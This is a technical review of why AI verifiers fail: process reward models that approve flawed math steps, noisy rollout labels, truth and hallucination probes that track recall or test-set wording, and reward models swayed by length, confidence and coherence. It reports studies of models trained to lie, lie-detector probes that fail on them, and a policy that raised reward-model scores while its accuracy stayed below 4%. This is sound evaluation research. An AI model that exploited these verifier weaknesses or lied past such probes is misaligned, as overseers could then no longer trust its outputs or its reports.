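A process reward model scores every step, so a right final answer should influence it less. Sun and colleagues tested three such models and Jev, which grades the solution as a whole. The four rejected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rejected 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. When it wrongly approved a solution, its lowest step score was typically above 0.8, about the same as for a sound solution.

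The researchers suggest two causes but test neither. The models may give too little weight to earlier steps, and so approve a step that is correct by itself but doesn't follow from what came before. Or the cause may be training labels that come from rollouts.

Math-Shepherd's rule needs only one success among $N$ rollouts for a positive label. If each rollout succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of such a label is

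$$1-(1-r)^N$$

as *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model repairs the mistake in one rollout out of ten. With eight rollouts, a common number, the step has a 57% chance of a positive label. With 32 rollouts the chance is 97%, so extra sampling makes this kind of labelling error more likely. A developer could use the fraction of successful rollouts as the label instead. The wrong step would then get about 0.1, but so would a valid step in a problem that the model rarely manages to finish.

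In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined both errors using solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. Rollouts placed that step too early mainly on problems the model rarely solved. For a strong Qwen model, they placed it too late mainly on problems the model usually solved, because it could often recover from the mistake. Using a better model for the rollouts therefore doesn't remove the problem.

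One of their corrections divides the success rate after a step by the model's success rate from the start of the problem and caps the result at 1. This stops a valid step from getting a low label just because the problem is hard. But it can't detect a wrong step that the model reliably fixes, because the success rate after that step is as high as it was at the start.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared rollout labels with human labels. Across seven models used to produce the rollouts, the labels were right for only 61% to 67% of steps. The researchers then had a language model read each successful rollout and discount it as evidence for any step that a later step explicitly corrected. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the accuracy of the labels from 61% to between 68% and 71%, depending on which language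 model judged the rollouts.

Process reward models trained on the labels were also tested on how well they located the first error in a solution or recognised that there was none. The F1 score, which here combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions, rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones. It reached 57.4 when labels that strongly conflicted with the reward model's predictions were also replaced by those predictions. When choosing the best of eight answers, the final model scored 75.9%, barely better than the 75.8% from a majority vote.

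This correction works only when the rollout openly revises a step. If a solution skips a step and the rollout silently fills the gap, the judge may have nothing to notice. Sun and colleagues suspect that gaps and misordered steps often lead to false positive labels in this way.

Zhang and colleagues found a further sign that process reward models come to judge answers instead of steps. In existing models, the lowest score in a solution often fell on the step that states the final answer. To correct this, they kept only the training solutions for which rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the data. They used this filter for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best of the process reward models on the flawed solutions. Unfiltered rollout labels therefore can't fully explain its failures there, although a solution with a small gap in its reasoning could pass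 both checks.

### Too few wrong steps

A process reward model can also become lenient if its training data contains too many correct steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PRM800K, a large set of solutions with human labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are. The two figures differ because one mistake makes a solution wrong, even if the other steps are correct.

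With cross-entropy loss, when the model has no information about a step, the best score is 0.731, the overall share of correct steps. If its only information is a feature twice as common in wrong steps as in correct ones, the best score is still 0.58, so a developer who uses a threshold of 0.5 would approve the step.

Agrawal and colleagues call the resulting leniency overcrediting. They measured it on PRMBench, which tests process reward models on reasoning with deliberately planted errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B approved 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones. The imbalance in PRM800K can explain this at most indirectly, since the model was trained on different data. Another process reward model, GenPRM-7B, tended the opposite way and rejected 48% of the correct steps.

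Outside mathematics, *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Process reward models again tended to overlook errors, while general language models prompted to find errors tended to report too many. So prompted graders aren't lenient about everything, and their leniency towards solutions with right answers may depend on the kind of flaw.

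To reduce overcrediting, Agrawal and colleagues propose PRISM, a training method that uses pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. The loss depends only on the difference between the two steps' scores, as in ordinary preference training, so the overall share of correct steps no longer matters. About 26,000 pairs came from human labels. The researchers made many more by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong continuation. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root counts as wrong if it appears before the algebra that produces it. Training starts with pairs that are easy to tell apart and moves on to harder ones.

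| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Wrong steps approved | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairs from human labels only | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Added later steps, but ordinary loss | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Full PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Most of the improvement needed both the paired loss and the added steps. The added steps resemble the shuffled and missing reasoning that process reward models fail to catch, since each is a statement that may be true but comes too early. PRISM might help with those flaws, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test it on them. PRISM might also teach a model to penalise any step that looks like the end of a solution, including a legitimate shortcut.

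PRISM makes the model stricter, which a developer could also do by raising the threshold. But PRISM still had the better trade-off on PRMBench when the researchers compared the two models across thresholds. The gain mostly disappeared on ProcessBench, which uses errors that language models made themselves. The F1 score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

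Agrawal and colleagues justify accepting more rejections of correct steps with an argument about choosing among sampled answers. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right and $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that the verifier approves. If the verifier approves every right answer and the system picks at random among the approved ones, then with many samples the chance of picking a right answer approaches

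$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

If whole answers had the same error rates as steps, then with $p = 0.3$ this limit would be 38% at the original model's rate of approving wrong steps and 48% at PRISM's, no matter how many samples are drawn.

If a verifier sometimes approves wrong answers, each right answer it rejects raises the share of wrong ones among those it approves. The researchers say that rejecting right answers only slows the search, because the system can draw more samples, but this is true only if the verifier never approves a wrong answer. Including the rejections lowers the limit for PRISM from 48% to 44%, compared with 37% for the original model.

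## Truth and hallucination probes that read recall, wording or format

A statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" has no steps to check, so a verifier for factual claims has to rely on information stored in the language model. If the model's hidden states differed between true and false statements in the same way on every subject, one probe could flag falsehoods on any topic, even when the model's own output was wrong. Researchers call such a difference a truth direction. Their probes have often scored well, but in several cases they did so by detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as plain wording or a famous subject.

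### The early case for a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives these texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises

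$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything. Before training, the method subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from each "Yes" hidden state and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. CCS often did well with very few examples, which Burns and colleagues took as a sign that truth is a prominent, easily found feature.

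In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell tried the supervised version with SAPLMA, a small neural network that took a hidden state and predicted whether a statement was true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorising the facts of one topic. It worked well on the new topics.

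*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a careful early study, examined LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters using short, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, even though the two kinds of statement seem to have little in common besides truth.

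A truth probe could be reading how probable the text is instead of whether it is true. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate probable from improbable text that made no factual claims. These probes classified statements as true or false less accurately than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the truth probes must have used something more than probability.

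They also tested whether the model uses the direction. While the 13-billion-parameter model judged Spanish translations, they shifted its hidden states along a probe's direction and measured the change in its verdict. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements about cities, plain and negated, gave a direction that scored 0.85. Logistic regression on the same statements gave a direction that scored 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well.

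But a direction computed from probable and improbable text scored 0.70 in the same test, even though it classifies truth poorly. This may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the Spanish translations. A direction can therefore change whether a model labels statements true or false even if it does not represent truth.

Marks and Tegmark could not separate truth from what people commonly believe, because all the statements they used were uncontroversial. Research on how models learn to encode truth gives a reason to expect the two to be close. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. The model first memorised facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, because telling the two kinds of text apart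 helped it predict what came next. This mechanism would probably place a falsehood on the "true" side if otherwise accurate sources repeated it.

### Objections to the first probes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can score as well on the CCS loss as a probe for truth. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes the first term $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$. The second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The loss therefore can't distinguish a probe for the truth of an answer from a probe for, say, whether the question mentions a cat.

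The proof doesn't show which feature training will find. To test this, the researchers used CCS probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Which feature a probe learned depended on its random starting weights.

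No real dataset looks like that, so they tried a more natural insertion, a sentence saying what a character called Alice thought of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But the prompt made Alice unusually important by calling her an expert whose answers everyone copies. With a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

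Labels would have prevented the "Banana" failure, because the random words couldn't predict the right answer, but they don't help when a correlate matches truth throughout the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and SAPLMA on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. According to a later summary by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, adding "not" to the statements reduced SAPLMA's accuracy by about 20%.

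A small example shows how negation can fool a probe. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $a$ be +1 if the city and country in the statement belong together and −1 if they don't. For "Paris is in France", both are +1. For "Paris is not in France", $a$ is still +1 but $t$ is −1. So $a = t$ in plain statements and $a = -t$ in negated ones. If a linear probe computes $w_1 t + w_2 a$, its scores are

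$$(w_1 + w_2)\,t \ \text{ on plain statements}, \qquad (w_1 - w_2)\,t \ \text{ on negated ones}$$

With positive weights and $w_2 > w_1$, the probe ranks every plain statement correctly and every negated one backwards, giving AUROCs of 1 and 0 respectively. If the training data contain equal numbers of plain and negated statements, $a$ no longer predicts the label, so using it does not help the probe fit the data. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposite statements to the training data made their probes more accurate on new datasets.

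### How far a truth direction carries over

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0. They separated true statements from false ones but scored the false ones higher, as in the example. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well.

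Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states lay along each of two directions, one that reverses under negation, like $a$, and one that doesn't, like $t$. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.10. By layer 12 they were equal, at about 0.33 each, and after that the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. An earlier study had concluded from layer 12 alone that representing truth always requires both directions. Poulis and colleagues argue that at this layer the model has only partly computed how "not" changes the statement.

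Stronger models seem to represent truth more consistently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, the probes succeeded on:

| Model | Topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
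| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's negative result came more from the language model than from the probes. That is plausible, although the criterion for success here is easy to meet. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions were still equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. The two failures in that model might have disappeared a few layers later.

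In the same paper, Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe creates the truth direction itself. When they replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, which indicates that the probes relied on something the language model had learned.

Their probes also helped to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. The model answered 55% of the questions correctly, and 64% of the answers that the probe accepted were correct. By these figures, the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The modest gain in accuracy may not come from detecting truth. The researchers pooled answers to many questions, so a probe that recognised familiar questions would also have raised the accuracy.

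A new task is a bigger change than negation. Azizian and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's own answers were right, using seven sets of questions that covered trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on general factual questions worked on other factual questions, but most other combinations of training and test sets failed. Training on six sets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem. This suggests that the hidden states have no easily readable truth direction common to all seven sets, because training on six different tasks should have favoured one.

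The title's claim that the probes are orthogonal is less well supported. The researchers count a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. But the probes have 3,584 weights, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so a similarity of 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. Orthogonal probes could also read the same property from different parts of a redundant hidden state. The failures to transfer are better evidence than the angles that the probes read different properties.

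Poulis and colleagues found a similar limit using tasks whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One task was to determine whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on them. The hidden state therefore contained the answer for the longer lists, but training on the shorter lists did not teach the probe to find it. The harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed to the gap.

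Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the learned direction almost orthogonal to the one learned without the question. In some cases the question helped. A probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on factual statements without the question and 1.0 with it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered the statements themselves in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) and also found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed.

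### Recall as the correlate

Researchers supplied all of these statements and could choose facts the model was likely to know. A hallucination detector has to judge what the model writes, including its mistakes. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such detectors mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject.

Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can lead a model to a correct statement about his career there, but it can also lead to the false claim that he was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this kind of error an associated hallucination. Their example of a correct statement is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he actually taught there and studied elsewhere. If a model has learned nothing about a person called Brenda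 Johnston and still names Portland as her birthplace, the error is an unassociated hallucination.

To sort errors into these two kinds, the researchers ran each prompt a second time and blocked attention from the subject's name. Attention carries information from one token to another, so the model had to answer without using the name. They measured how much this changed the probabilities of the possible next words. They classed an error as associated if the change was greater than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

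Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 of 12,293 factual prompts correctly. The other completions were 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and about 1% on the most obscure subjects.

The researchers then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, with these AUROCs:

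| What the detector uses | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral 7B gave much the same pattern, with 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones.

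Page views (last row) can't depend on the model's answer, yet they detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe did. Much of the success of hallucination probes could therefore come from recognising obscure subjects. This is another form of the difficulty correlate, since a model tends to get questions about obscure people wrong.

Probes trained specifically on associated errors, where lack of recall was no longer a useful clue, still reached an AUROC of only 0.69 at best. Mixed training data alone therefore doesn't explain the poor results. Even the 0.69 may not come from detecting truth. By definition, associated errors depend on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does. If about half of the correct answers fall below that average, a detector that measured only this dependence could reach about 0.75.

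The probe on the last token used only the model's final layer, so a probe on a middle layer might do better. But the middle layers may also contain little information about correctness. If the model has stored Chicago as Obama's birthplace, nothing would lead it to represent that answer as false.

The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. This is a problem in deployment because the undetected errors concern famous subjects, which people ask about more than obscure ones.

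### Test sets that contain the answer

The format of a test set can also create a correlate of correctness. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods of detecting hallucinations on six public test sets. Four of the sets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt, so a detector may be able to tell them apart by their wording alone.

As a control, the researchers used a score that doesn't use the language model. It measures the word overlap between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, giving more weight to distinctive words. The table compares its AUROC with those of SAPLMA and DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed to read how the hidden state changes between layers. Both probes were run on Llama 3.3 70B.

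| Test set | Answer in prompt | Text similarity | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

A text-similarity score of 0.98 means that the wording gives the labels away, but not that every detector takes advantage of it. SAPLMA evidently didn't on HaluEval, where it was close to chance. DRIFT's 0.96 looks more suspicious, and the researchers tested it directly by having the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions. DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62. Two other methods scored a perfect 1.00 on the original version, which no one should take as evidence that they detect hallucinations. (Text-only baselines like this one are useful well beyond hallucination detection.)

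Supervised probes still performed well on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields that the paper treats as freely generated. SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. These scores should be compared with the 0.77 that text similarity reached on the same set, rather than with chance. An automatic grader supplied the labels, so the probes may have partly learned what that grader tends to mark as correct.

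In RAGTruth, a model answers from passages in its prompt, and human experts mark whether the answer is faithful to them. The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this test set, around chance, but its results table has two exceptions. A probe scored 0.39, and a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78. If the 0.78 is correct, the paper's conclusion about RAGTruth is too pessimistic.

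The contrast between HaluBench and RAGTruth fits the idea that probes read recall. A model can misreport a passage about a subject it knows well, so recall would be a poor guide on RAGTruth. The data don't test this explanation, and the sets differ in other ways. But the signal on HaluBench wasn't general, since a DRIFT probe trained there scored 0.52 on RAGTruth and 0.60 on TruthfulQA.

### When the model's output departs from the truth

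A probe has a better chance of tracking the truth when the model represents the right answer but outputs something else. The "quirky" models described earlier did this. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly tracked the truth on Bob's, where the models answered wrongly. The result comes from 96 quirky models, which the team built from eight base models and twelve tasks.

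Fine-tuning removed little information about the truth from the hidden states. A final-layer probe trained on correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's hard questions and 0.867 on Alice's. The team also trained probes to predict Bob's wrong answers on Bob's prompts. On Alice's prompts, where the model answered correctly, these probes did not switch to following its output. So the probes seem to learn a feature that matches their labels, rather than simply detecting what the model is about to write.

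How well this worked depended on the layer. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's lead over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's lead. A developer can apply this rule using only prompts on which the model is trustworthy, which matters because labels for the other prompts would usually be unavailable.

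CCS did better here than Farquhar and colleagues' results would suggest. When it worked on Alice's prompts, it rarely followed the model's output on Bob's. But its supposed advantage is that it can train on questions no one can label. When the team trained it on all the questions, the share of the performance gap it recovered fell from 54% to 15%. It was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, replacing a single prompt format with a mixture of formats reduced the recovered share from 67% to about zero, while most of the supervised probes changed little.

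These experiments trained and tested each probe on the same task, changing only the name and the difficulty of the questions, so they give less reason to expect that a probe will catch lies in general. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two probes and two other detectors on a wider range of lies. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. But both probes performed much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed.

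On those 13 models, the only detector that remained strong was a judge that read their written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). Cooney points out that this comparison favours the judge. The study had to verify the models' beliefs in that same reasoning, so it selected beliefs that a reader of the reasoning could find.

Role-play raises a further problem, because the model may produce falsehoods that its assigned character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. A probe could do well on a mix of ordinary and role-played answers by recognising the character, since the character's answers are more often false. Comparing true and false answers under the same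 character's prompt removes that clue, just as comparing attempts at the same problem removes difficulty as a clue. Many of the probes failed, particularly in this comparison.

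## Reward models that score coherence, fluency and length

A person comparing two answers may prefer one because it is right, or because it is longer, better organised or more confident. A preference reward model learns only from the choice, not from the reason for it. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives each response to a prompt a score $r$ and assumes that annotators prefer response A to response B with probability

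$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The pairwise loss given earlier, $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, is the negative logarithm of this probability for the choice the annotator actually made.

Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, perhaps because longer answers were more often complete. If a reward model could measure nothing but length, it would give the longer response some fixed lead $d$, with an average loss of

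$$-0.7\log\sigma(d) - 0.3\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, so $d = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Suppose the model can also use a quality cue that points to the chosen response in 80% of pairs. That cue adds a lead of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If the two cues err independently, the best score adds their leads, and a better but shorter response still scores 0.54 higher. But if bold headings are a third independent cue, as reliable as length, the two style cues together add 1.69. A worse response that is longer and has headings then scores about 0.31 higher than the better one, although the quality cue is the most reliable of the three.

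### Length and confidence in recent models

Older reward models often gave long answers high scores regardless of quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether this is still true of five open models, four of them recent and close to the best available. For each grade-school mathematics problem in a set, they had a language model write a wrong answer and a right answer, each about 180 words long. They then had it rewrite the right answer into a wordier version of about 480 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one.

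| Reward model | Concise right answer | Wordy right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old model did no better than chance when the answers were equally long, so its 83.7% came from favoring longer answers. The four newer models favor shorter ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The model that padded the answers may also have introduced mistakes, which could explain some of the drop.

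The bias towards answers that sound confident is larger and more uniform. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the four newer models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge at least 94% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. They measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average absolute correlation was about 0.1, but it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model. Familiar phrasing can therefore affect a score. However, these were real responses of varying quality, so part of the correlation may reflect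 which models write better answers.

### Deleting the question

Reward models trained on correctness labels don't learn annotators' tastes from them, but they can still rely on a solution's coherence. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this on four open reward models for mathematics. Three were process reward models (two from the Skywork-o1 family and one based on Llama 3.1 8B), and the fourth was an outcome reward model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B.

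Some tests left the solution alone and deleted the question, replaced it with an unrelated one, or changed its numbers. Others kept the question and deleted half of the solution, or everything but the final answer. With the smallest Skywork model, deleting the question changed the scores least. Changing the question's numbers had a much larger effect, especially on grade-school problems, and so did leaving only the final answer.

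Xu and colleagues show these changes only as distributions, so the clearest effect sizes come from a second experiment, in which a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. The table gives the average accuracy over four sets of problems. Without selection, the average was 24.8%.

| Input to the reward model | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
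|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question deleted | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of solution deleted | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of solution deleted | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Unrelated question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The outcome reward model kept about 70% of its benefit without the question. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model kept nearly all of its benefit when choosing among 16 solutions written by a stronger model. The score was 67.2% without the question, 67.4% with the complete input and 64.4% without selection.

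Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent, and that the question matters little. The first claim is better supported than the second. For the Llama outcome model, deleting the question did as much damage as deleting half of the solution. Solutions to word problems also tend to repeat the important numbers, so a reader could check much of the reasoning without seeing the question, but would not notice if a solution misunderstood the question and then reasoned correctly. Xu and colleagues did not test such solutions separately, though they would show most directly whether the models score consistency instead of correctness.

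The results for unrelated questions are what a perfect verifier would produce. All eight solutions are wrong answers to the new question, so it would give them the same low score, and the choice would be random. The Llama models' fall to about 24% therefore does not show a flaw in them. A verifier's scores should also change sharply when the numbers in the question change, because the old solution no longer answers it. Oddly, changing a few numbers moved the Skywork scores more than replacing the whole question, although both make the solution wrong. One explanation is that the model compares the numbers in the question and solution without checking much else.

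### Rewording and planted errors

The same oddity appears in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which tested two process reward models with 7 billion parameters, a Skywork model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four kinds of edit should not affect the score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the other four change the problem or the reasoning. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and people reviewed those that changed the score by more than 0.5. The table gives the average changes in score.

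| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder words within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |

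Rewording changed nearly all scores by less than 0.1. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that these models have largely overcome the length and style biases of earlier reward models. But the edits may have been too small to reveal a length bias. In their example of a wordier step, the edit adds about 20 words, while Fein and colleagues added about 300 words to each answer.

Stability under rewording also doesn't show whether a model detects bad logic. A model that gave every solution 0.7 would pass the rewording test perfectly. So would a model that scored only fluency, because GPT-4o's rewrites are as fluent as the originals. Rewording preserves both logic and fluency, so the test can't show which one the score depends on. A test for logic needs edits that change the logic but not the fluency, like the last two in the table.

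The Qwen model usually scored a solution much lower when a false assumption was added, although it missed a substantial number of these edits. The Skywork model's score hardly changed on average. This may be partly because the models learned to predict different things. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score. The Skywork model estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, and they used its score at the last step. In their example, the added text assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the solution then continues as before. If the final answer is still right, a high score is correct for a model that predicts success, even though the step is invalid. The same difference between outcome and local validity affects step probes.

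The paper's results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. In its text and plots, the Skywork model reliably penalises the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, while the Qwen model largely fails to. In its table, the Qwen model's scores change more, by an average of −0.32 against −0.20 for the Skywork model. Either way, at least one of the models often accepts a solution to a different problem. Some of the averages may understate the models' sensitivity, because ProcessBench includes faulty solutions whose scores may already have been low.

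The Qwen score fell by 0.85 when the numbers changed and the solution stayed just as fluent, so Tiwari and colleagues' description of such models as fluency detectors is stronger than these tests support. Their better evidence comes from training a language model on the scores, which raised its rewards while its accuracy stayed below 4%.

### When an earlier step is wrong

In most training data, a step that fits what came before is also likely to be correct. After a mistake, however, a step that builds on the error is coherent but wrong, and a step that corrects it contradicts the earlier text. Kim, In and colleagues (2026) used this in *PAIR* to find out what probes on AI agents measure. The agents solve tasks through a series of tool calls, and a score for each call could serve as a reward in training.

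The researchers took 229 recorded runs from the GTA benchmark and 1,000 from ToolBench. In each run, they chose a turn other than the last and had a language model rewrite it with a plausible mistake, such as giving a tool the wrong argument or misreading its output. They changed nothing else, so the last turn, which the probe had to judge, was identical in the clean and altered runs. Any difference in a probe's accuracy therefore came from the earlier mistake.

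Linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained using only clean runs, which had no planted mistakes. Some probes used the hidden states of the last turn. Another used four numbers from each attention head: the largest attention weight, the spread of the weights, and the shares of attention that went to earlier turns and to the current turn. The hidden-state probes had the higher AUROC on clean runs, but planted mistakes lowered their AUROC much more than the attention probe's.

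Accuracy also seemed to depend on how far back the mistake was. On ToolBench, the hidden-state probes were 85% to 90% accurate when the mistake was in the turn just before the last, and 60% to 68% accurate when it was seven or more turns back. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model settles into the false account as more turns follow it. But only the longest runs can have a mistake that far back, and those runs may be harder to judge for other reasons.

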